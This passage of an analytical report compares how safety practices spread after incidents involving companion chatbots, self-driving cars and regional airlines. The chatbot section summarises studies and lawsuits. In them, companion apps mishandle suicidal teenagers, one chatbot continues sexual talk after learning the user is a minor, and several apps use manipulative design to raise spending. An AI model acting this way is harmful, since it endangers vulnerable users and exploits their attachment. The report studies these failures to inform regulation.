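|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line message and tighter limits for minors | Garcia's lawsuit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers | A lawsuit by two Texas families |
| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity reports for parents | Continuing lawsuits |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls for ChatGPT | The August lawsuit |
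| November 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits, regulators' questions and a new state law |
| January 2026 | Meta | Suspension of teenagers' access to its AI characters | Press reports, regulators and lawsuits |

Character.AI went further than OpenAI, which kept teenagers as users and gave their parents more control. The ban was probably easier for Character.AI to accept because, by its own account, under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. Even so, the ban came 13 months after the first lawsuit. Character.AI attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, though a federal judge had also increased the company's legal risk in May 2025 by allowing most of Garcia's case to proceed.

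Character.AI, the smaller company, began giving parents information about their children's use six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI may have copied it, but OpenAI had been sued only a month earlier, and that lawsuit explains the timing at least as well. Meta also acted under pressure of its own. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) cites reports that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children.

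In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Google was a defendant because it had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. The settlements left open whether the companies were legally responsible for the deaths. Lawsuits like these may not reach lesser-known apps, because a family suing a company with few assets and no rich partner has little prospect of compensation.

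The restrictions also had drawbacks for teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of young users' accounts, found that some objected to losing emotional and creative support along with sexual content, and wanted narrower limits. A teenager who loses access to a well-known chatbot can also install one with weaker safeguards, much as the banned image models moved to another site.

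### Whom the FTC and California reached

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots: Alphabet (Google's owner), Character.AI, Instagram, Meta (Instagram's owner), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Character.AI was the only small specialist company among them.

The FTC orders required companies to provide information, such as how they tested their products, limited access by age and used personal data, but did not require them to change their products. Answering an order can still make a company examine its practices and worry about enforcement, but makers of lesser-known companion apps felt this pressure only if they expected to receive an order too.

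California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, applies much more widely. It covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in California. Unlike the frontier-model laws, it has no threshold of revenue, staff or users, though it exempts some types of product, such as customer-service bots.

Under SB 243, a companion-chatbot operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise
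- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives small operators a reason to comply even if no state official has heard of them, though the reason is weaker for operators that have no assets or are based abroad.

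The protections for minors depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so an operator that never asks may avoid having to apply some of them. Asking is not enough either. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* includes a user's account of a chatbot that kept using sexual language after learning that the user was underage.

Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, object that rules for companion chatbots focus on disclosure, procedures and documents, all of which a company can have while its chatbot still handles a crisis badly. Their article is an editorial and does not test SB 243. California will not provide official figures soon, because operators' first annual reports on crisis referrals are due in July 2027.

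### Well-known and lesser-known chatbots

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of chatbots' behaviour. It covers 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. One researcher posed to each chatbot as a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use, for 75 conversations in total. Two paediatricians then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had given them.

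| | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Median monthly visits | 1.8 million | 152 million |
| Minimum age of 18 | 60% | 40% |
| Any age check, such as a date of birth | 33% | 40% |
| Published policy on self-harm | 47% | 100% |
| Appropriate answers | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 11% | 73% |

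Companion chatbots were more likely to set a minimum age of 18 but slightly less likely to check users' ages. Adding an age limit to the terms of service is much easier than teaching a chatbot to handle an emergency.

The statistical tests treated the 75 conversations as independent, although each chatbot supplied three. This overstates the precision of the results, but the differences are too large to be explained that way. More seriously, the study compares kinds of chatbot, and company size varies with the kind. A companion chatbot has to stay in character and keep the user talking, which may make it respond worse in an emergency whatever the size of the company. Comparing large companies' companion products with small companies' general assistants would separate the two effects.

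Brewster and colleagues finished their analysis in July 2025, before Character.AI's ban and SB 243. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, found a similar gap. The researchers posed as vulnerable people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis. Companion apps fully recognised the crisis in 49% of trials, compared with 93% for general-purpose models. They also gave 1.6 to 4.8 times as many harmful responses as general-purpose models, depending on which of the 12 combinations of person and stage was tested. The two studies used different measures, so their figures can't show whether the gap narrowed.

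Companion apps often responded harmfully even after detecting danger. This weakens laws that rely on detection and referral, because a chatbot can show a crisis-line number and still continue a damaging conversation.

General assistants have weaknesses too. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, found that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier versions when a young person states an intention directly. The improvement could come from lawsuits, better models in general, or both. But when a campaign group posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, 44% of the answers were harmful.

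### Apps that escaped attention

Most research and legal inquiries have concerned major platforms, so Rauh and colleagues examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script through each app, before and after paying for a subscription, while other members of the team recorded what they saw. All five apps used manipulative design to increase spending or engagement, which shows that commercial pressure to keep users attached remained strong. Erotic content was also common. The study did not test how the apps handle a crisis and took no measurements before the lawsuits, so it can't show whether their makers had improved anything.

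Published policies give little sign that lesser-known apps copied Character.AI. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the policies of six romantic-chatbot platforms. All six claimed to protect minors, but the English-language ones mostly just declared an age limit. Nomi disclosed almost no technical safeguards of any kind. The Chinese-language platforms described stronger protection for minors, which may reflect Chinese regulation more than any American lawsuit. Some apps may do more or less than they say in their policies.

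Lessons from an incident may also fail to reach companies founded after it. Rauh and colleagues cite counts of 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. At least 251 of the July 2025 apps, about three quarters, were therefore absent from the 2024 count. Even if every company operating at the time of Garcia's lawsuit had learned from it, most apps active nine months later could still have lacked the safeguards it prompted.

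App stores are well placed to reach these newcomers, since nearly every mobile app needs a listing and many take payments through the store. Google told Thorn that its store's rules prohibit content that exploits or abuses children. But Rauh and colleagues found apps with manipulative designs in that store in November 2025, a year after the first lawsuit, so any pressure from the store had not eliminated those designs. If Apple and Google required evidence of crisis testing before listing a companion app, even a developer with no lawyers and no knowledge of the earlier deaths would have to do the testing to reach most of its customers.

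## Self-driving cars after the fatal Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Dozens of other companies, from Ford and General Motors (GM) to start-ups, were testing similar cars on American roads, and developers have now had more than eight years to learn from the crash.

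### What investigators found at Uber

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross its path. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had designed the software to brake in an emergency only if braking could prevent the crash altogether, so the software left the response to the test driver. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

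The test driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the test drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber knew that phones were a problem. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 drivers using them and dismissed nine. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

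Lack of money does not explain these gaps, because the cars already had cameras, much as OpenAI already had monitoring software that it did not run on its July test. The NTSB put more weight on the absence of people who knew how to manage safety. Such people might have recognised that the driver in Tempe, who had made the same trip 73 times, was at risk of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less carefully the more reliably it works.

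| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Checks on test drivers | Recordings, rarely reviewed | Camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away |
| Emergency braking | Volvo's switched off, Uber's limited | Both active, even if they can only soften the impact |
| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | Software did not expect them to cross | Software allows for it |
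| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department under an experienced manager |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash and permanently closed its Arizona operation in May, according to Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018). It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again* (2018) reported that San Francisco and Toronto would follow, but in November 2019 Uber was still driving a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh office.

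Uber's simulation showed that the new software would have braked in time to save Herzberg. Uber ran that test itself, but outsiders could confirm that it had added a second driver to its cars and created a safety department. A second driver costs about the same per car at any company, while a safety department is a fixed cost, so it costs more per car at a company with fewer cars.

### Who paused and who carried on

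Toyota stopped its public-road tests within days. It told Bloomberg that it was worried about the emotional effect on its test drivers, according to Quartz's *Despite Uber’s fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. This concern does not imply that Toyota suspected a similar flaw in its own tests. Toyota had still not resumed more than a month later, when TechYes reported its promise to return to the roads within weeks. Nvidia's stated reason was closer to vicarious learning. It said that it was suspending tests "to learn from the Uber incident", according to TechRadar (2018). It is unclear how long the suspension lasted or what Nvidia learned.

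Other large companies carried on. Ford kept testing, and GM kept its plan to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019. BMW said the crash would not affect its project, according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* reported that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had announced it would add up to 20,000 cars. Waymo may have had good reason to think its own tests were safer, so carrying on does not prove indifference.

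Two smaller developers, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, paused testing at the city of Boston's request. CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston* reported that the city reviewed their procedures and let them restart after just over a week, with safety measures such as emergency braking "still in place". The wording suggests that the review mostly confirmed what the companies were already doing.

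Boston could act quickly because it controlled access to its streets. Optimus Ride was already sending the city progress reports. The report for the quarter of the crash, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), records no incidents and describes what the company learned from driving through its first New England winter. When Boston opened the whole city to nuTonomy that June, it required quarterly reports and notice of each move into a new neighbourhood (Engadget, 2018). nuTonomy already belonged to the car-parts supplier Aptiv, so its ability to meet these conditions is weak evidence about whether start-ups without a rich owner could meet them.

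### Voluntary reports and a voluntary permit

In 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 subjects, such as cybersecurity and user training. It did not require or grade these assessments. By late 2019, 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. In 2020, 23 companies had filed one and 66 held California permits, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

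The ratio therefore rose from about 26% to 35%. It is only a rough measure of participation, because some companies that filed may not have tested in California. Waymo and GM had filed before the crash, so it did not start the practice. The filings also varied in substance. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some were detailed and technical while others were "marketing brochures".

There is no full count of filers by company size, but NHTSA named 12 early ones. Eight were large companies or belonged to one: Apple, Bosch, Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz, Nvidia, Uber and Waymo. The other four, Navya, Nuro, Starsky Robotics and Zoox, were smaller specialists, so small companies could evidently manage the paperwork. The great majority of permit holders had not filed, and they can't all have lacked the money to write a report.

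Pennsylvania's scheme was also voluntary but got a much better response. Officials published testing guidance in July 2018 and told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. A developer that wanted the state's permit had to explain how it trained its drivers and dealt with inattention. All six companies testing in the state applied, and officials sent every application back for more information before approving it. By late 2019 all six had two people in each car, although the guidance let companies use one person at low speed, or at higher speeds with extra training.

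The officials thought companies applied because the permit served as a stamp of approval. If so, a state that reads what companies send and gives them something valuable in return can get wide participation without requiring it by law. But the sample is only six companies, including Uber, and some of the others may have used two drivers before the crash.

Arizona made no changes after the crash, so in November 2019 any other developer could still test there just as Uber had. The NTSB asked Arizona to start reviewing applications and asked NHTSA to make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. The NTSB (2020) again urged NHTSA to make wider use of the self-assessments, and the NTSB (2021) still listed safety requirements for road tests among the basic issues to settle.

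### The carmakers' consortium

In April 2019 the engineering society SAE International announced the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). AASHTO Journal's *SAE to Lead New Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium* describes the consortium's aim as developing principles that any developer, manufacturer or integrator of the technology could use. The early membership was much narrower. When Volkswagen joined, the AVSC listed the other members as Ford, GM, Toyota, Uber, Daimler and Honda.

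Smaller developers joined the consortium later. By 2023, its ten core members included Aurora, Motional, Torc Robotics and Zoox (AutoVision News, 2023). Torc Robotics' *Consortium Works to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023) says the membership included manufacturers, developers and fleet managers. But Torc belonged to Daimler Truck, Zoox to Amazon, and Motional to Hyundai and Aptiv, and no small independent start-up was a member.

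Such a start-up could still read the consortium's best practices, which Motional notes are open access. The first, AVSC (2019), was issued in November 2019 and covered how to choose, train and oversee test drivers, the weakness that the Tempe crash had exposed. It sets out what drivers should do before, during and after each trip and how the team should respond to an incident. Members were to support it in their own operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019). SAE International (2020) incorporated it into its general recommended practice for road tests.

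A small developer could therefore copy for free the practices that the largest companies had agreed on, including Uber after its fatal crash. There is much less evidence that anyone put them into practice. In December 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI's test-driver procedures, according to the AVSC. But Argo was well funded, with backing from Ford and Volkswagen, so the audit is little evidence of what small developers did.

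### A duty for companies of every size

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order applied regardless of a company's revenue, staff or fleet size. Companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it and send an update within ten days. They had to report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly. NHTSA could seek penalties of almost $23,000 for each day of a violation, so a report a month late could cost nearly $700,000, which is trivial for GM but might put a start-up out of business.

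The order solves part of the problem with self-assessments, because a company cannot fill a crash report with general statements about its values. But the reports do not include how far each company's cars have driven, so readers cannot tell whether a crash reflects a poor safety record or bad luck. A developer that oversees its drivers badly also does not have to report anything until one of its cars crashes.

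The Uber crash was only one reason for the order, and perhaps not the main one. The order came three years later, under a new administration, after a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

California's older rules also apply to every permit holder. Companies testing there must report crashes and, each year, how often their systems disengaged (the computer gave up control or the driver took over). The NTSB cites a criticism by Koopman and Osyk that this can reward the wrong behaviour, because a developer can improve its figures by letting the computer keep control in situations where a cautious company would have the driver take over.

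### Cruise

The order got its most serious test in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which GM controlled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior managers and about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid a $1.5M penalty for the incomplete reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report.

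The penalty was tiny compared with the more than $10bn that GM spent on Cruise. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could not earn money from driverless rides without them. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance programme.

The voluntary measures had covered Cruise. GM had filed a self-assessment describing Cruise's cars, and Cruise was a core member of the consortium, but neither the self-assessment nor the membership could make Cruise's managers candid with a regulator.

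Few changes at other developers are documented. Waymo kept carrying passengers and expanded the following year. Torc and Zoox joined the consortium five weeks after the crash, but they had probably decided to join before it, since companies rarely decide on and complete such a step that quickly. Rivals had some reason to treat the affair as Cruise's own problem, because what Cruise failed to tell officials hurt it most. A competitor could conclude that it only needed to be more honest, and that change would leave little public trace.

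### When the weaker companies disappear

An industry can look safer after an accident even if no company has learned anything. Suppose four of ten developers testing cars oversee their drivers properly. If three of the other six close, the share with proper oversight rises from 40% to 57%, although the remaining seven have changed nothing. The closure of small meat plants after new food-safety rules could have the same effect on that industry's figures.

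The early growth in self-assessments came from new filings, not from companies closing. Seven more companies filed, which raised the ratio of filers to California permit holders from 26% to 35% even though the number of permit holders grew from 62 to 66. Later comparisons are less reliable because the number of permit holders had dropped to around 30 by 2025, which would raise the ratio even without new filings.

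In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a younger company with fewer staff, and to invest $400M in Aurora. By then Uber was probably more careful than many of its competitors, so its exit, unlike those of weaker companies, may have lowered the industry's average standard of safety. Uber had expected to need until 2024 to build its full safety management system, and it left before finding out whether the system would last. Some of what its staff had learned probably went with them to Aurora, giving the smaller company experience it could not have got from reading the NTSB's report. DiMaggio and Powell's account of professional norms would predict this.

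Some careful companies also closed, including Argo AI, which shut down in October 2022, ten months after its audit. Starsky Robotics, one of the small early filers, closed in 2020. Its founder wrote that investors had been far more impressed by new features than by safety work, though he had an interest in explaining the failure that way. Still, companies in this industry mostly closed when their funders lost patience with the cost, so closures did not reliably remove the least safe ones. Cruise was an exception, because the crash and its cover-up contributed to its closure. That closure probably raised the average standard of safety practice, simply by leaving Waymo with a larger share of driverless trips.

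### Small developers' reporting in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, self-assessments were still voluntary and crash reporting was still compulsory for developers of any size, but NHTSA relaxed the reporting rules that June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer have to report a self-driving car's minor crash if it causes $1,000 of damage or less. The change saves small companies some work but makes it harder to spot a pattern of minor collisions before a serious one happens.

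In July 2026, California added a duty for manufacturers of any size. Police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the state within 72 hours. It is unclear how completely small developers report under either system. A company with five test cars may go years without a crash, so its empty record would not show whether it had two attentive people in every car or one distracted person.

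## Regional airlines after the Colgan Air crash of 2009

Major American airlines often pay regional airlines to fly their passengers to smaller cities. The major airline usually sets the timetable and paints its name on the aircraft, while the regional airline employs the pilots. On 12 February 2009, Flight 3407, operated by the regional airline Colgan Air as Continental Connection, crashed into a house on its way from Newark to Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

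The largest airlines already had safety programmes that many smaller ones lacked. The government first asked the smaller airlines to adopt them and later passed a law, so we can compare what each approach achieved.

### What the large airlines already did

Flight-data analysis uses equipment that records more than a thousand measurements throughout each flight. An airline that routinely studies these records can notice, for example, that its pilots often approach a certain runway too fast, and retrain them before anyone crashes.

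Error reporting supplies information that instruments do not record. A pilot or mechanic who promptly reports a mistake is protected from punishment by the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. The protection does not cover crimes, deliberate violations, accidents or mistakes involving drugs or alcohol. FAA officials estimated that 95% of the information from such voluntary programmes would otherwise stay hidden, according to *Aviation Safety* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

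With a safety management system, an airline uses this information across the whole company. It follows a set procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, choosing remedies and checking later that the remedies worked.

GAO found active flight-data programmes at 21 of the 25 largest airlines but only 11 of the 65 smaller ones, which each carried fewer than five million passengers a year. Smaller airlines estimated that the equipment cost $12,000 for a new aircraft and up to $35,000 for an old one. An airline with 15 old aircraft might pay $525,000 before hiring anyone to analyse the data.

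Error reporting needs little equipment, but employees have to trust it. Between 2006 and 2008 four large airlines and their pilots' unions suspended their reporting programmes, partly because pilots feared punishment. All four had restarted or were restarting them by June 2009.

### The same rules since 1997

The gap between large and small airlines was in safety practices that the law didn't require. Until the 1990s, airlines could fly scheduled passengers in aircraft with up to 30 seats under lighter rules than the major airlines followed. After several commuter crashes, the FAA issued a rule in December 1995 that put scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 or more seats under the large airlines' rules. Commuter airlines had until March 1997 to meet most of the requirements, and years longer to make some changes to older aircraft.

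Colgan and Continental therefore had the same regulations and regulator. Yet Scovel (2010), in *Progress and Challenges With FAA's Call to Action for Airline Safety*, reported that the last six fatal commercial accidents had all involved regional airlines. Calvin Scovel was inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes FAA.

His count leaves out an accident in December 2005, when a Southwest jet slid off a Chicago runway and killed a child in a car. If we include it, regional airlines had six of seven fatal accidents while flying about half of domestic flights. If they had been as safe as the large airlines, there would still have been about a 6% chance of their having at least six of the seven. The record was therefore a warning, but only weak evidence that regional airlines were less safe. Two of the six regional accidents resulted from poor maintenance, which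 flight-data analysis might not have revealed.

### What went wrong on Flight 3407

As the aircraft slowed on its approach to Buffalo, a device shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose lift. He should have pushed the column forward to gain speed. Instead he pulled it back four times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deadly plane crash near Buffalo underscores safety gap, official says*.

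The NTSB named the captain's response to the stall warning as the probable cause. It criticised the crew for failing to watch their speed and for breaking the rule against unnecessary conversation during an approach. It also found Colgan's procedures for choosing a speed in icing conditions inadequate.

According to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*, neither pilot had adequate training for an unexpected stall, and the captain's earlier performance should have shown Colgan that he needed extra training. The FAA had recommended in 2006 that airlines track pilots who repeatedly struggled. The advice was voluntary, and Scovel reported that in 2009 more than 20 airlines had still not fully followed it.

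Both pilots had commuted hundreds of miles to their base at Newark and had rested in an unsuitable place before the flight. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired them but could not determine how much it contributed to their mistakes. Their scheduled hours were not at issue. Most of Colgan's Newark pilots commuted, and the company had not advised them on managing the resulting fatigue or enforced its crew room policy. According to NTSB slides, Colgan provided guidance on fatigue and revised its training after the crash.

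Colgan was also growing fast, expanding by 30% when it added 15 aircraft of the type that crashed and pilots to fly them. According to the NTSB, the FAA's inspectors were learning the new aircraft alongside the pilots they supervised. Most of the Colgan examiners whom investigators interviewed had never worked at another airline under the same rules. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the company had few people who could bring in professional norms from elsewhere.

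### The call for voluntary action

On 15 June 2009, the FAA met with airlines and unions in Washington. It then wrote to all the airlines operating under the large-airline rules, asking them to promise in writing to set up flight-data analysis and error reporting. It also asked the major airlines to make sure their smaller partners adopted the majors' most effective safety practices.

The FAA's *Answering the Call to Action on Airline Safety and Pilot Training* (2010) reports replies from 80 of the 98 airlines still in business. Those 80 operated 99% of the aircraft, so most of the 18 that did not reply must have been very small.

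Scovel sorted the replies by what the airlines promised.

| Reply | Flight-data analysis | Error reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Already had it | 14 | 50 |
| Planned to start | 41 | 19 |
| Did not plan to start | 22 | 8 |
| Gave no clear answer | 3 | 3 |

Twelve airlines said they were too small for flight-data analysis or could not afford it. If all the others had kept their word, at least 55 airlines would have had a programme, but only 38 had one in January 2012. Closures and mergers explain some of the shortfall. The FAA also set no deadlines and did not follow up with airlines that made vague promises or those that never replied.

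According to the FAA's report, 94% of aircraft belonged to airlines that had both programmes or intended to start them. An NTSB slide gives the same 94% as the share of aircraft at airlines with flight-data programmes in January 2010, up from 43% three months earlier. A jump that large is hard to believe, and the later figure probably includes airlines that only intended to start a programme.

Some airlines acted quickly. The FAA told the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2010 that it had approved 12 new flight-data programmes since July 2009. Only three airlines had set up error reporting for the first time.

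### Which airlines had the programmes

The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) lists each airline's programmes and fleet as they stood nearly two years after the crash. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act, but Challenges Remain* (2013) gives totals by fleet size for one year after that.

| Programme and date | More than 50 aircraft | 16 to 50 aircraft | 15 or fewer aircraft |
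|---|---|---|---|
| Error reporting, January 2011 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Error reporting, January 2012 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Flight-data analysis, January 2011 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Flight-data analysis, January 2012 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 11 of 23 (48%) | 5 of 41 (12%) |

Among airlines with more than 50 aircraft, the share with flight-data analysis rose by 19 percentage points because the group shrank while the number with a programme stayed at 22. The five additional programmes were all at airlines with 50 aircraft or fewer, so this practice did spread a little. Error reporting did not become more common among the smallest airlines. The two sources may have counted fleets differently, which could have moved a few airlines from one group to another.

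The industry-wide figures also make the spread of error reporting look faster than it was. The share of airlines with a programme rose from 57% in December 2009 to 68% in January 2012, mostly because the total number of airlines fell from about 100 to 88. The number with a programme rose only from about 57 to 60.

The FAA asked airlines why they lacked flight-data analysis or error-reporting programmes. For flight-data analysis, 45 of the 76 reasons they gave concerned company size, cost or aircraft that were hard to fit with the equipment. For error reporting, only 16 of 44 concerned size or cost. The other reasons for lacking error reporting included disputes between managers and unions.

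Congress had told FAA to help smaller airlines start flight-data analysis and error-reporting programmes. FAA considered a demonstration of affordable flight-data analysis but dropped it, citing a lack of funding. One airline waited almost seven months for FAA to approve an error-reporting programme that its managers and union had already agreed on. Small operators can benefit from help designed for them. In Alaska, GAO credited an industry group, the Medallion Foundation, with improving the safety of small aircraft through training and audits.

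### The influence of major airlines

Airlines with and without error reporting differed in type of business as well as size. All eight medium-sized airlines that lacked it in January 2011 mainly carried cargo. Every regional partner of a major airline in that size group had error reporting, including Colgan, with 48 aircraft. Cape Air, a passenger airline with 62 mostly very small aircraft, was an exception and had none of the programmes.

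A major airline has a strong reason to care about its regional partner's safety, because its own name is on the aircraft. It can also refuse to renew the partner's contract. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model depends on OpenAI in a similar way, but OpenAI has less reputation at stake if users do not know whose model they are using. Unions may also explain part of the pattern among airlines, since many regional pilots belonged to the same union as pilots at the majors.

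The crash seems to have changed contracts very little. Of the 80 airlines that replied to the FAA, 35 said their agreements already covered partners' safety practices and 29 said they had no partners. Only one offered a new commitment. In a more favourable account published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA's administrator said that all 33 airlines asked had held or planned safety meetings with their partners. Meetings may have helped, but they are a smaller step than requiring a practice by contract.

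Employees may also distrust a programme that their airline has adopted. The president of the main pilots' union told Defense Daily that managers at Colgan and its parent company, Pinnacle, had not changed their ways, and that error reporting would fail if airlines used it for discipline. He represented one side of a labour dispute, but the earlier suspensions at four large airlines make his warning credible.

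### The law of 2010

In August 2010 Congress passed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act, which required the FAA to write new rules. The FAA missed the deadline for each of the four main rules.

| Subject | Deadline for final rule | Final rule | Airlines had to comply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' rest | August 2011 | January 2012 | January 2014 |
| Pilots' qualifications | August 2012 | July 2013 | August 2013 |
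| Crew training, including stalls | October 2011 | November 2013 | March 2019 |
| Safety management systems | August 2012 | January 2015 | March 2018 |

None of these rules exempted small airlines that flew under the large-airline rules, although the rest rule left out cargo flights.

The qualifications rule raised the minimum flying time for a new co-pilot from 250 hours to 1,500, with lower minimums for military pilots and graduates of aviation courses. It affected regional airlines most, since the majors already tended to hire experienced pilots. At two regional airlines that the inspector general's staff visited, more than three quarters of the co-pilots lacked the certificate the rule would soon require. The rule would not have disqualified either pilot in the Colgan crash, because both had flown more than 2,000 hours.

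Great Lakes, a small regional airline, avoided the rule on some flights by removing seats from 19-seat aircraft until they had nine. This put those flights back under the lighter rules that the FAA had kept for the smallest aircraft in 1995. Great Lakes suspended its flights in 2018 and blamed a shortage of pilots.

The FAA estimated that requiring safety management systems would cost the industry about $224M over ten years. That averages $2.5M for each of roughly 90 airlines, though a small airline would pay less than a large one. Small airlines had worried that the rule would require a system designed for a big company, but the final version lets each airline fit its system to its size and the complexity of its flying. Every airline must also give employees a confidential way to report hazards, but this requirement does not oblige the FAA to protect them from punishment. Flight-data analysis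 is still voluntary.

With new rules expected, 80 of 84 airlines had joined FAA's trial of safety management systems by the time of the inspector general's review, and three of the four that had not were small. But airlines hesitated to spend money on pilot mentoring before FAA had decided what to require, much as Mistral waited for the details of the EU's AI Act. Seven of the nine airlines that the inspector general's staff visited had no formal mentoring programme.

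In 2024 the FAA extended the requirement for safety management systems to charter companies and the smallest commuter airlines. They have until May 2027 to comply, nine years after the deadline for large airlines.

### The safety record since the crash

For more than ten years after the Colgan crash, no one on board a US regional airliner flying under the large-airline rules died in an accident. That period ended in October 2019, when a PenAir aircraft overran a runway in Alaska and a piece of propeller killed a passenger.

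The new rules cannot explain the first part of this record. Regional airlines had six fatal accidents in the six years ending with the Colgan crash. At that rate, the chance of no fatal accidents in the four and a half years before the qualifications rule took effect was about 1%. Either the airlines were very lucky or their flying had already become safer.

Voluntary programmes and changes that airlines made in anticipation of the law may have contributed. Fatal accidents were already falling across the industry before 2009, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the crash. Because serious accidents are so rare, statistical studies of many airlines are better suited than this case to separating these causes.

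Mergers and closures changed the industry at the same time. Colgan stopped flying in 2012, and Pinnacle became part of Delta the following year. When a large airline buys a small one, the small airline's crews can gain access to the buyer's programmes even if their managers learned nothing from an accident.

The evidence is clearer on the spread of practices than on deaths. Most regional partners already had error reporting, probably partly because of their ties to major airlines. The voluntary appeal probably led some airlines to add flight-data programmes, mainly those large enough to afford them. Only the law required all of the smallest airlines to have a safety management system and confidential reporting.

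On 29 January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet flying as American Eagle collided with an Army helicopter over Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. PSA belonged to American Airlines and had both error reporting and flight-data analysis by 2011, so the accident is poor evidence that regional airlines had let these programmes lapse.

The NTSB mainly blamed the FAA, which had allowed a helicopter route to run close to the path of landing jets. FAA records showed more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA had not acted on this data, although it had urged airlines to analyse theirs.

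## Meat plants after the Jack in the Box outbreak of 1993

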